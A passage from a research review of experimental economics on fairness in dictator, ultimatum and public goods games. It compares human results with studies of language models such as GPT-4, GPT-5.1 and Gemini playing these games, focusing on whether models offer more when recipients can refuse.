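Dana, Weber and Kuang found that ignorance can serve the same purpose. Their dictators could choose an option that paid them slightly more without knowing whether it would harm the recipient. Finding out was free, but many didn't, and fair choices were less common than when the consequences were plain. The researchers called this freedom to act selfishly without feeling selfish "moral wiggle room". A similar excuse can work on responders. Güth and Kocher describe an ultimatum game in which proposers could avoid learning what the responder would earn, and responders then accepted almost every offer.

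These findings are evidence against a stable concern for the recipient's earnings, but they don't show that dictators are selfish. Most of List's dictators didn't take the extra dollar, although there was no penalty for taking it. Capraro and colleagues conclude that people have moral preferences, meaning that they want to do what they consider right, and that what they consider right depends on the available options and how the instructions describe them. For example, someone who believes that decent people share a windfall may also believe that not stealing is decent enough when stealing is allowed.

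The effects of wording aren't consistent, however. In some experiments, dictators were more generous when the money initially belonged to the recipient and the dictators decided how much to take. Other experiments failed to replicate this.

Dictators might also give because someone is watching. The recipient usually doesn't know who they are, but the experimenter may. *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game* (Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing, 2014) reports an online experiment in which neither the other participants nor the experimenters could identify anyone. Pairs of students in Zurich divided 300 simple addition problems between them. If the responder refused the proposed division, the total rose to 600, and the three versions of the game differed in who had to do most of the extra work.

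Even in complete anonymity, proposers more often tried to leave the responder with nearly all the work when the responder was weak. But participants' donations to the Red Cross didn't change with their power. This suggests that power affects how people treat someone they are bargaining with more than it affects their general willingness to give. With only 98 completed games across the three versions, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in donations.

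A powerless person may also do worse when someone powerful is present. In an experiment that Güth and Kocher describe, a proposer split money with a responder, who could refuse for the whole group, and a third person, who could do nothing. Neither the proposer nor the responder seemed to care much about the third person, though a later experiment with newspaper readers found some concern. The original result suggests that people who give a quarter of the money in a two-player dictator game might not give a similar share to every powerless person their decisions affect.

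### Contributions with and without fines

In the public goods game, the threat of punishment can have a much larger effect. Players in Fehr and Gächter's experiments who met new partners each round contributed just under a fifth of their tokens without punishment and well over half with it. In groups that stayed together, punishment raised contributions from less than 40 percent to about 85 percent. Most of the cooperation had disappeared by the last round when players couldn't punish each other, but contributions held steady or increased when they could. In a 2002 version, players paid to fine others even though no two players ever met twice, so they couldn't benefit if the people they fined contributed more later.

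How much punishment raises contributions depends on whom people punish. Herrmann and colleagues found that contributions in Boston rose with punishment from about 9 of 20 tokens to 18. In Athens, where participants often fined people who had contributed more than they did, contributions were about 6 tokens with or without punishment.

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect across a much wider range of rules. The researchers recruited 7,100 people online and ran 360 versions of the game, in 180 pairs that differed only in whether players could punish one another. Groups had between 2 and 20 members and played for 1 to 30 rounds. The researchers also varied the cost and impact of fines, the return from the pot, whether players could talk or reward one another, and whether the tokens started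 in the pot or in players' own accounts.

Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of players' tokens. In a second set of experiments, with new versions of the rules and more groups playing each one, it raised them from 74 to 82 percent. These effects are much smaller than Fehr and Gächter's, probably in part because contributions were already high without punishment. For instance, players in many groups could talk to each other, and people who have agreed to contribute may not need the threat of a fine.

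Punishment often left groups poorer, even though they contributed more. Alsobay and colleagues measured earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everyone contributed everything and nobody paid for fines or rewards. In the first set of experiments, the average fell from 0.71 to 0.63 when punishment was possible. In the second, it fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect varied widely with the rules. In one cluster of similar games, punishment raised the score from 0.56 to 0.80, and in another it lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.44.

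In Herrmann and colleagues' game, a fine of one point destroys 4 tokens in all, so the group breaks even only if the fine leads members to contribute almost 7 extra tokens. A fine can make up for this loss if it deters free riding for many rounds, but not if it starts a feud.

Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of how punishment would affect earnings. It also changed the effects of other rules, including the benefit of a longer game. No single number can therefore describe how punishment affects human players. Contributions are a better guide to strategic fairness than earnings, which also depend on how much people spend on fines.

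### The pattern a model would have to match

A model that behaved like an average person would offer 40 to 50 percent in the ultimatum game and give 20 to 30 percent in the dictator game. Its ultimatum offers would usually be 10 to 25 points higher than its dictator gifts. A model that gave exactly 25 percent in every dictator game would match the human average but not the human distribution, which has clusters at nothing and at half.

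The model's offers should also fall as a refusal does less damage to the proposer, as offers did in Debrecen and Leiden. They might rise again when the recipient has no power at all. The model should make these adjustments from the instructions alone. The Finnish proposers did so before they had lost any points, so never having experienced a refusal doesn't by itself excuse a model for missing the threat.

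In the public goods game, the model should contribute something without punishment and usually more with it. Among people, punishment raises contributions by amounts ranging from almost nothing in Athens to more than 40 points in Fehr and Gächter's stable groups. A fair comparison therefore needs human players under the same rules, including the same group size, price of fines and opportunities to talk.

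A model that understood the rules and still gave half to powerless recipients would be more intrinsically fair than most people. If it offered half when recipients could retaliate and nothing when they couldn't, it would be more strategic than the proself students in Leiden, who still offered almost a third when a refusal could hardly hurt them.

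## What did the first experiments with language models as subjects test?

The first researchers to give these games to language models mostly wanted to know whether a model could stand in for people in an experiment. They judged the models by how closely their answers matched people's, and usually had each model play only one of the two bargaining games. Two of the 2022 to 2024 studies described below used both. In one, GPT-4 split the money evenly whether or not the recipient could refuse. In the other, GPT-3.5 recommended giving more to a recipient who couldn't refuse than to one who could, the reverse of what people do.

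All of these models are now obsolete. By 2026, economists were running both games on ten models at once, including GPT-5.1. The early work still matters for its methods and because it led to the claim that language models replicate human fairness.

### Homo silicus

Economists often reason about *homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues goals rationally. They give this person a budget, information and preferences, and deduce what the person would do. In 2023, Horton proposed using a language model in the same way, except that the researcher runs the model instead of deducing the answer. He was the only author of this first version of the paper, which later gained co-authors. Horton expected this *homo silicus* to be informative because the model's training text contains social knowledge. The main use would be to try out experiments cheaply before running them on people. All the experiments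 in the 2023 version cost about 50 dollars.

One of the first experiments repeated dictator games by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people chose between two fixed divisions of money. In one game, the chooser got 400 either way, and the other person got 400 or 750. About two thirds of people chose to give the other person 750. In another, the chooser could take 200 and leave 800 for the other person, or leave both with nothing. Everyone took the 200. People often refuse a fifth of the money in an ultimatum game, so those refusals seem to be aimed at the proposer as well as at the unequal result.

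Horton gave these choices to four versions of GPT-3, either with no instruction or with a sentence saying that the player cared only about fairness, only about the total payoff or only about their own payoff. The most capable version, text-davinci-003, usually chose as instructed. Without an instruction, it chose whatever gave the two players the most in total. The three smaller versions almost always picked the first option whatever the instruction, possibly just because it was listed first.

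People's choices varied, but the model's didn't unless Horton gave it different motives. Horton calculated that a mixture of 15 percent fair, 32 percent efficient and 52 percent selfish players came closest to the human results. The experiment showed that a model could act out a motive when asked, but not whether the model's own generosity depended on the recipient's power, because the recipient had no power in any of these games.

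Another experiment used a question that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler had put to the public in the 1980s. In the scenario, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from 15 to 20 dollars the morning after a snowstorm. In the original survey, 82 percent of people called this unfair or very unfair. Horton varied the new price from 16 to 100 dollars and gave the model political views ranging from socialist to libertarian. Moderates and libertarians found 16 and 20 dollars acceptable, but no simulated respondent accepted 40. Saying that the store "raised" the price instead of "changed" it made a difference in only one case.

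Here the model was judging someone else's behavior, with no money at stake. The answers suggest that it had learned a norm against price gouging, but a model can know a norm and still follow it only when breaking it would leave the model worse off. Horton also didn't vary whether customers could retaliate, for instance by shopping elsewhere. The two remaining experiments, on a road safety budget and on hiring dishwashers, didn't involve retaliation either.

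### Simulated players in the ultimatum game

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) tested whether models could predict which offers people refuse. Their prompts described a proposer offering a responder between $0 and $10 of a $10 sum, and ended just before the responder's decision. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "accept" and "reject". They used 10,000 pairs of names to simulate different people.

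The largest of the five models, text-davinci-002, closely matched human acceptance rates. Its simulated responders almost always accepted offers of half the money or more and rarely accepted a tenth or less. The smaller models accepted low and high offers about equally often. Acceptance also depended on the names given to the players. Simulated men accepted 2 dollars from a woman 60 percent of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man only 20 percent of the time.

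A selfish proposer needs this kind of knowledge to be strategically fair. At those acceptance rates, offering 2 dollars would earn the proposer an average of 4.80 dollars from the men and 1.60 from the women, compared with nearly 5 dollars from an even split. But Aher and colleagues simulated only responders, so they didn't test whether a model would use this knowledge when making an offer.

Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, had GPT-4 play both roles for five rounds, with 100 dollars to divide in each round. Guo prompted every player to pretend to be a human who maximizes payoffs and thinks strategically, and added either "fairness concern" or "selfishness" to each prompt. Guo ran 100 games for each pairing.

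| Proposer and responder | Mean offer | Change after acceptance | Change after refusal | Share of offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, selfish | 28.6 | −3.7 | +6.2 | 5.0% |
| Selfish, fair | 30.9 | −3.1 | +4.9 | 17.8% |
| Fair, selfish | 38.8 | −1.6 | +4.0 | 0.6% |
| Fair, fair | 40.3 | −0.8 | +7.6 | 4.4% |

Proposers lowered their offers after an acceptance and raised them after a refusal, as strategic players would. Even the selfish ones offered about 30 dollars. But Guo had instructed all of them to think strategically, so the results don't show how GPT-4 would behave without that instruction. The fair proposers' average of about 40 dollars matches the human average, but without a dictator game we can't tell how much of it they would have given if the responder couldn't refuse.

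Such descriptions, or personas, also complicate the work of Kitadai and colleagues, who tried to reproduce 1,000 ultimatum decisions from MobLab's classroom games. In 2023, they gave each simulated GPT-3.5 player a randomly generated age, gender and personality. The offers resembled the students', with a peak at half, but the responders hardly reacted to the size of the offer. A 2024 follow-up by Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues, *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-Like Decision Making*, removed the personas. The offers then fit the human data less well, but the responses fit better. Nearly all GPT-4 proposers offered exactly half.

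Kitadai and colleagues then added ten examples of real decisions to the prompt, and one version also gave reasons for the decisions. When the prompt included reasons, GPT-4's most common offer usually fell to 40. Responders given either kind of example accepted almost everything above 20 and refused offers of 10 or less. The researchers concluded that better reasoning moves models toward the selfish behavior that game theory predicts. But an offer of 40 is far from zero and about twice what these responders would have accepted. The examples may also have influenced the offers directly, since the researchers took them from human games and wrote the reasons themselves.

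Sreedhar and Chilton (2025), in *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, simulated "greedy" and "fair" players over five rounds. They judged 87.5 percent of the games consistent with human behavior when a separate GPT-4 agent played each role, and 50 percent when a single GPT-4 wrote out both sides. A greedy proposer's opening offer met the standard for human-like behavior if it was below half. That standard can show whether a model follows its assigned personality, but it's too loose to detect how the threat of refusal affects an offer.

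*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) had models send part of 10 dollars to a recipient, who received three times the amount sent. In one version the recipient could send money back, and in the other they couldn't. Neither version let the recipient refuse the money. A model that sent more in the first version might be hoping for a reward, which is a strategic motive but a different one from fearing a refusal.

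### ChatGPT and 88,595 people

In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had the same chatbots play both games and compared them with 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played on MobLab's platform. The chatbots received the same instructions as the people and played each role 30 times in separate sessions.

GPT-4 always offered exactly half in both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, so its offer gap was zero. MobLab's students offered about 11 points more when the recipient could refuse. GPT-3.5's answers varied more, but like GPT-4, it was on average more generous than people in both games.

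Mei and colleagues nevertheless found that GPT-4 passed their version of the Turing test. They drew one choice at random from GPT-4 and one from the human players, and checked which was more common among people. Across all the games, GPT-4's choice won or tied more often than a second randomly drawn human choice did.

This test rewards typical answers. As Mei and colleagues point out, a player who always makes the most common human choice can never lose. Such a player would pass while showing none of the variety in human choices. The test also scores each game separately, so a chatbot can do well in both the ultimatum game and the dictator game without changing its behavior between them.

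Mei and colleagues estimated that the chatbots acted as if they gave equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's. This could explain why they cooperated in games where cooperation increases the total payoff, but it doesn't explain an even split in the dictator game, where the total is the same however the dictator divides it.

The chatbots became significantly more generous when the researchers asked them to explain their choices or told them that a third party would be watching.

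### Advice that ran the wrong way

Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing strategic fairness. For *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns but not to strategic risk*, published in *Scientific Reports*, they planned in advance to compare ultimatum offers with dictator gifts.

Schmidt and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 for advice instead of having it play, partly because people ask chatbots for advice. Each prompt was written as if from a player who had to divide 10 euros, or respond to a division, and wanted to know what to do. The researchers submitted 600,000 prompts, varying the model's temperature and the age and gender of the person asking.

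| Temperature | Advised ultimatum offer | Advised dictator gift | Offer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 66% | −27 points |
| 1.0 | 42% | 65% | −23 points |
| 1.5 | 44% | 63% | −19 points |
| All | 41% | 64% | −23 points |

The model advised dictators to give away nearly two thirds of the money, more than twice what people typically give. When the recipient could refuse, the model advised offering less than half. The gap between the two amounts was largest at the lowest temperature, so random answers can't have caused it.

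A negative gap like this suggests either an error or a change in attitude between the games. The model advised offering less than half, so fear that responders would refuse an overly generous offer can't explain the gap. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the model may have treated the dictator game as a chance to be kind and the ultimatum game as a competition, though their experiment couldn't test this.

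The model also misunderstood the refusal rule. When the researchers asked how much a proposer would have after the responder refused an offer of 2 euros, it consistently answered 10 instead of 0, though it answered all the questions about the dictator game correctly. Its failure to recommend a higher offer in the ultimatum game therefore isn't evidence of intrinsic fairness. But the misunderstanding doesn't explain why the model recommended a lower offer in that game. If it had simply mistaken one game for the other, its advice should have been the same in both.

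The advice did change when the recipient could refuse, but in a direction that would make refusal more likely, which is what the title means by "not to strategic risk".

The first half of the title, on "reciprocal concerns", refers to how the model responded to the other person's behavior. In one version of the dictator game, the recipient had earlier given the dictator between 1 and 10 euros. Each extra euro raised the recommended gift by about 0.45 euros. Oddly, when the earlier gift was small, the model recommended giving less than in the ordinary dictator game, where there was no earlier gift. It recommended giving more only when the earlier gift was large.

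To study responses to unfairness, Schmidt and colleagues compared ultimatum responders with people who faced the same choice when nobody had made them an offer. In both cases, the person could accept a small share or leave both sides with nothing. The model almost never recommended leaving both with nothing when there was no proposer to blame. When there was one, it recommended refusing the lowest offer about 4 percentage points more often at a temperature of 1 and 11 points at 1.5, but the difference was negligible at 0.5.

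This part of the evidence is weak. Other statistical methods reversed some of the effects, and a higher temperature can produce more refusals by making a two-way choice more random. People also refuse more often than the model recommended.

The model's advice may differ from what it would do as a player. Schmidt and colleagues also compared this advice with human decisions rather than human advice, so a difference might arise only because people recommend more generosity than they practice. They had planned to collect answers at a temperature of zero, but a coding mistake prevented this, and OpenAI had updated the model by the time they noticed.

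### Did models replicate human fairness?

The early studies found several similarities between models and people. Simulated responders refused low offers, and some simulated proposers offered close to 40 percent on average. But these similarities are weak evidence of why a model offers what it does.

| Player or adviser | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift | Offer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from meta-analyses | 40% | 28% | +12 points |
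| GPT-4 playing, Mei and colleagues | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 advising, Schmidt and colleagues | 41% | 64% | −23 points |
| GPT-4 told to be fair, Guo | 39–40% | Not played | Unknown |
| GPT-4 told to be selfish, Guo | 29–31% | Not played | Unknown |

In Schmidt and colleagues' ultimatum game, GPT-3.5 almost exactly matched the human average, but their dictator game showed that this match was misleading. Guo's fair proposers came just as close to the human average in the ultimatum game, but they might have given anything from nothing to well over half in a dictator game.

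Even results from a single game can conflict. Schmidt and colleagues cite an experiment by Johnson and Obradovich in which text-davinci-003 gave human partners about as much in a dictator game as people do. When Schmidt and colleagues asked the same model for advice, it recommended giving 64 percent. The difference may come from asking for advice instead of a decision, or from other details of the prompts, but either way the model had no single level of generosity to compare with people's.

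Models also overestimated how generous people are. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2024) gave GPT-4 the instructions from 94 standard dictator experiments and asked it how 1,000 people would choose. It predicted an average gift of 42.4 percent, but the real average was 30.6 percent. In the experiments with detailed results, it predicted that 22 percent of people would give everything, but only 8.5 percent did. It correctly predicted that fewer people would give when dictators could also take money from the recipient.

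GPT-4 predicted a range of choices when asked about a population, but gave exactly half every time Mei and colleagues asked it to play. A model can predict that people differ, or that they respond to incentives, without its own choices reflecting those predictions.

### Agents that carry over from one game to another

Later simulation work began to compare behavior across games. In their 2026 revision, Horton and colleagues replace a single model's default answer with a group of simulated players. They base the players' instructions on a theory, such as the idea that some people care about equality and others about the total payoff. They adjust the group until its choices match those of people in one set of games, then test the same group in a different but related set.

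Horton and colleagues applied this method to Charness and Rabin's games. They fitted the simulated players to human choices in the dictator games, then used them to predict choices in two-stage games, where one person moves first and the other responds. Manning and Horton set out the full method in *General Social Agents* (2025) and, according to Horton and colleagues, showed that it can substantially improve predictions in new settings that have no human data yet.

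In the revised paper, Horton and colleagues also warn against relying on simple demographic personas, which can produce caricatures. They recommend repeating each experiment with many versions of the prompt, so that researchers can't just report the wording that worked best. They reran the snow shovel question at different temperatures, in different contexts, and after translating it into other languages and back into English. They also published their code so that others could repeat the experiments on newer models.

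The same method could provide a demanding test of whether models understand strategic fairness. Researchers could fit a group of simulated players to human gifts in the dictator game, then have them make offers in the ultimatum game. The dictator data contain no information about refusals, so any increase in the selfish players' offers would have to come from what the model had already learned about how people react to low offers. But because the researchers would have assigned the players' motives, the result wouldn't show how the model divides money without an assigned motive.

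## Do language models offer more when the recipient can refuse?

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether models' offers depend on the threat of refusal. Ten models played both games under closely matched instructions. Five offered more when the recipient could refuse, as people do, and the other five offered less.

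### The experiment in India

The design comes from *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertac and colleagues, 2011), in which 916 villagers in Northeast India played the ultimatum game. Each pair divided 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees. The smallest sum equaled about an hour and a half of local wages, and the largest about 1,600 hours.

Proposers offered a smaller share as the sum grew: 24 percent of 20 rupees, 17 percent of 200, 14 percent of 2,000 and 12 percent of 20,000. Only 24 of the 458 proposers divided the largest sum, so the last figure is rough. Responders also became less likely to refuse an offer of a given percentage, and Andersen and colleagues found that refusals approached zero at the highest stakes.

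These proposers offered 19 percent on average, about half the usual human figure. The researchers wanted to see how responders would react to low offers, so they wrote instructions that encouraged proposers to offer little. Proposers read that a responder who wanted to earn as much as possible should accept any positive offer, so the lowest offer would leave the proposer with the most money.

Polachek and colleagues gave the models the same text, which weakens the fear of refusal that the comparison is meant to detect. A selfish proposer who believed the advice would offer 1 rupee and have almost no offer gap. Compared with neutral instructions, these instructions therefore make a large positive gap stronger evidence of strategic fairness and a small gap weaker evidence against it.

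Polachek and colleagues changed the instructions as little as they could for the dictator game. They removed the option to refuse, called the other player the "receiver" and kept the advice to offer the minimum. The Indian experiment had no dictator game, so the difference between the models' offers in the two games can't be compared with a human difference under these instructions.

They also added a fifth sum, 200,000 rupees, and told the model that it already had either nothing or 493 rupees, the average that some of the Indian participants had earned beforehand. The two games, two levels of wealth and five sums made 20 conditions. Each model answered 150 times in each condition at its default temperature, replying with only the amount for the other player.

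### Offers and gifts, model by model

The averages below come from the paper's tables and give each of the five sums equal weight. The last column shows how much the gap varied across the sums.

| Model | Ultimatum offer (%) | Dictator gift (%) | Offer gap (points) | Range of gaps across sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 18.8 | 3.3 | +15.5 | +6 to +27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.4 | 22.4 | +15.0 | +10 to +24 |
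| GPT-5.1 | 45.3 | 34.1 | +11.2 | +1 to +30 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.9 | 15.1 | +9.8 | −6 to +19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | +3.7 | +2 to +6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 36.7 | 41.0 | −4.3 | −15 to +20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.5 | 6.8 | −5.3 | −13 to 0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.7 | 46.2 | −11.5 | −19 to −5 |
| GPT-4 | 22.5 | 48.8 | −26.3 | −32 to −18 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5.1 | 34.6 | −29.5 | −47 to −12 |

Two of the model labels may be wrong, since the paper's list of versions suggests that "Opus 4.1" was Claude Opus 4.5 and "GPT-5.1" was GPT-5. The text also gives conflicting lists of the models that offered more than people did. According to the tables, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o offered more than the Indian proposers at every sum that both groups divided. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro always offered less, and the other four varied.

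Several models changed their offers a great deal when the recipient could refuse, but in opposite directions. The ten gaps therefore average −2 points, which could be mistaken for evidence that models ignore the threat of refusal.

Opus 4.1 behaved most like a selfish player who expects refusals, giving 3 percent to recipients who could not refuse and offering 19 percent to those who could. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was 1 rupee. A selfish player would do the same if it accepted the advice that responders take any offer, but DeepSeek-R1 also made larger offers fairly often.

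GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like people. They gave substantial amounts to recipients who couldn't refuse, despite the advice to give the minimum, and offered 11 and 15 points more, respectively, to those who could. By the definitions used here, their fairness was partly intrinsic and partly strategic. Still, they offered about twice as much as the Indian proposers who read the same instructions.

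The gap between GPT-5.1's ultimatum offers and its gifts also depended heavily on the sum. Its offers stayed between 42 and 50 percent, but its gifts ranged from 13 to 47 percent. At 2,000 rupees, it gave 13 percent as a gift and offered 43 percent in the ultimatum game, while at 200,000 rupees it gave 47 percent and offered 48. A researcher who tested only the smaller sum would have concluded that the model was highly strategic, and one who tested only the larger sum would have concluded that it hardly responded to the threat of refusal.

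GPT-3.5 Turbo was even less consistent. With 20 rupees to divide, it offered about 2 percentage points more when the recipient could refuse. With 200,000 rupees, it offered less when the recipient could refuse (10 percent) than when the recipient could not (16 percent).

The gap tended to be higher in newer models from the same company. OpenAI's rose from −26 points for GPT-4 to −11 for GPT-4o and +11 for GPT-5.1, and Google's rose from −5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to +15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, had a positive gap, and Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest models tested, had a negative one. The companies have since replaced all ten models with newer flagships.

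The large number of answers can give a false sense of precision. When 200 rupees were at stake, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in all 300 dictator games and offered exactly 40 percent in all 300 ultimatum games, so repeating the prompts added almost no information. The researchers used only a handful of prompts for each game, which differed in just two numbers, and a small change of wording might have changed every answer.

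### Did half the models overlook the refusal?

Polachek and colleagues conclude that the five models with negative gaps don't understand the strategic difference between the games. This could be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for the size of the gaps. A model that ignored the refusal rule should have a gap near zero, but GPT-4 offered less than half as much when the recipient could refuse, and Kimi K1.5 offered about a seventh as much.

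Kimi K1.5 clearly reacted to something in the ultimatum instructions. It offered 1 rupee in all 600 ultimatum games with 20 or 200 rupees at stake, as the instructions recommended. The dictator game's instructions also recommended the minimum, but there it gave away 25 percent of 20 rupees and 47 percent of 200. The ultimatum instructions support their advice with an argument about how a rational responder would think. Kimi K1.5 may have recognized a textbook problem with a known answer and made low offers because it followed the game theory too closely.

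Intrinsic fairness alone doesn't explain the models' offers either. As dictators, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 gave recipients between 41 and 49 percent, even though they faced no penalty for giving nothing and were told plainly that giving less would pay more. If only intrinsic fairness guided them, they would also have offered about half in the ultimatum game, but they offered between 22 and 37 percent.

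These models had little chance of passing the test because they were already generous. A model that gives half in the dictator game can show a positive gap only by offering more than half when the recipient can refuse, and few responders would require that much. The same would apply to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that gave 46.4 percent in Zhang and colleagues' dictator game when it had no persona. But this ceiling would produce a gap near zero, so it doesn't explain GPT-4's gap of −26.

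The remaining possible explanation is the wording, and there is good evidence that it matters. When Mei and colleagues gave GPT-4 the instructions from MobLab's classroom games, it offered exactly half in both the dictator and ultimatum games. With the Indian instructions, its dictator gifts hardly changed, but its ultimatum offers fell to 22 percent. The two studies also differed in other ways, including the currency and probably the version of GPT-4, so the advice to offer little in the Indian instructions isn't the only possible cause.

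Polachek and colleagues also varied the wording of their own ultimatum prompt. All their prompts opened by asking the model to respond as if it were human, and a second version of the ultimatum prompt differed only in repeating this request near the end. The offers for this version are estimates from the paper's regressions, except for Sonnet 4.5's.

| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer, one request | Ultimatum offer, two requests |
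|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% | 40% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% | 30% |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% |

Repeating a single sentence raised Kimi K1.5's average offer by 30 points, enough to eliminate its negative gap. It also doubled Opus 4.1's offers, which would have widened its gap from 16 points to 36. Sonnet 4.5 instead offered less, exactly 30 percent every time. Polachek and colleagues didn't try repeating the sentence in the dictator game, where it might have raised gifts as well. Even so, a gap that one repeated sentence can remove is weak evidence of whether a model understands refusals.

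People are sometimes kinder to a completely powerless recipient than to one with a little power, and models may also have picked up this pattern. The Indian instructions present the responder's power as nearly worthless, since a sensible responder would never use it. A model following the human pattern might therefore be kind to the recipient in the dictator game and bargain hard with the responder. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it fits Schmidt and colleagues' negative gap less well, because that gap appeared without the Indian instructions.

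### Do models understand what a refusal does?

Polachek and colleagues didn't ask the models what would happen after a refusal, so their experiment doesn't show whether the five models understood the rule. Two other experiments suggest that models can read such a rule and still fail to act on it.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models as responders and varied how much they would earn by refusing. If a refusal pays 40 points, a responder who wants to earn the most should turn down anything below 40. Only one model set its minimum acceptable offer at the level the payoffs implied. Two others moved theirs in the right direction but not far enough, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. One model accepted every offer in all 540 games, including 10 points when refusing would have guaranteed it 40.

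Proposing is harder than responding, because a responder only has to compare two numbers, while a proposer has to predict that comparison. If most models respond incorrectly, some of them probably propose incorrectly too. According to the study, a model's average behavior in a bargaining game can't show whether it has a preference or isn't reacting to the situation.

A model can also recognize that others have a veto without predicting who will use it. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), Qwen3-Next-80B played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative, the proposer, chose one plan to put to a vote, and any no vote left every group with a fallback payoff. The proposer was shown all the payoffs and reminded that the plan needed three yes votes.

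The model chose a plan that benefited everyone in only 6 of the 60 games, whereas picking at random would have done so in 30 on average. In the other 54, some group would have lost points under the plan, and that group's representative always voted no. The proposals failed even as a selfish strategy, because the proposer's own group ended up with the fallback and would have done better with a plan that everyone could accept.

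Ali gave a second copy of the proposer the same information plus a count of how many groups would gain under each plan. In 31 of the 60 games, this copy chose a plan that benefited everyone. The proposer could have worked out the count from the payoffs, so at least part of the model's trouble was predicting the veto. This supports Polachek and colleagues' interpretation, although Ali tested a different model in a more complicated game.

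Misunderstanding probably contributed to the gap for some of the study's five models, but it can't explain gaps as large as GPT-4's and Kimi K1.5's unless the wording also contributed.

### Larger sums and richer proposers

If people are less likely to refuse when more money is at stake, a selfish proposer who knows this should make lower offers as the sum grows. Dictators can't be refused, so they have no such reason to lower their offers, and the gap between ultimatum and dictator offers should shrink.

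The Indian proposers lowered their offers by about 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the sum. Opus 4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered theirs by about 2 points on average, and most of the other models barely changed their offers or changed them erratically. Opus 4.1's offers did not fall steadily either. It offered 23 percent of 20 rupees, 37 percent of 200 and 8 percent of 2,000, a pattern that is hard to explain by any belief about responders.

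Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell at every step, from 6 percent of the smallest sum to almost none of the largest. Polachek and colleagues suggest that it was considering the money's value, but a model that always offered a token amount would show much the same decline, because 1 rupee is 5 percent of 20 rupees and a negligible share of 200,000. The same arithmetic could explain why DeepSeek-R1's gap narrowed from 6 points to 2.

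For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between offers and gifts grew instead. As the sum rose from 20 to 20,000 rupees, its gifts to people who couldn't refuse fell from 34 to 13 percent, while its offers to people who could refuse fell only from 45 to 37 percent. This pattern is strategic, but it doesn't reflect the low refusal rates at high stakes in India.

Wealth also affected models' offers more than people's. Andersen and colleagues found no significant difference in offers between human proposers who had earned money beforehand and those who hadn't. When the prompt said they already had 493 rupees, GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 offered about 15 points less, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o offered about 9 points less. Most of the other models offered 1 to 4 points less.

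Someone who dislikes being better off than others would, if anything, offer more after learning that they were richer. A wealthier proposer can also risk a refusal more easily, which might justify a lower offer when the sum is small. But 493 rupees hardly matters to someone dividing 200,000. Because Polachek and colleagues report the effect of wealth only for ultimatum offers, their results don't show whether wealth changed the offer gap or just made the models less generous in general.

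### Evidence from other recent studies

Several other recent studies cover one or both games but don't report the two averages needed to calculate an offer gap. The largest is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, in which Felipe Affonso had 25 models play 38 games, including both. The paper reports that Anthropic's models offered between 40 and 50 percent in the ultimatum game and that OpenAI's newest models offered less, but it doesn't give average dictator gifts. The individual choices are public, so others could calculate the gaps, though they would have little data on the most capable models, which played each game only once against each type of opponent.

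Most of Affonso's games also lasted ten rounds, and the models could see what happened in earlier rounds. A proposer can then learn from refusals, so an average over all rounds would mix that learning with what the model expected from the start.

The ultimatum offers can still be compared across the two studies. Among Affonso's Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 offered 37 percent under the Indian instructions. Another, Opus 4.5, may be the model that Polachek and colleagues call Opus 4.1. If so, the same model offered at least 40 percent in Affonso's study and 19 percent in theirs. Affonso's instructions described the rules without recommending a low offer, which again suggests that the advice made a large difference.

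*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) measured how much models gave in the dictator game, but in the ultimatum game it asked them only for the lowest offer they would accept. Araujo and Uhlig, in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, studied only the ultimatum game and found some very generous offers that reflected the risk of refusal.

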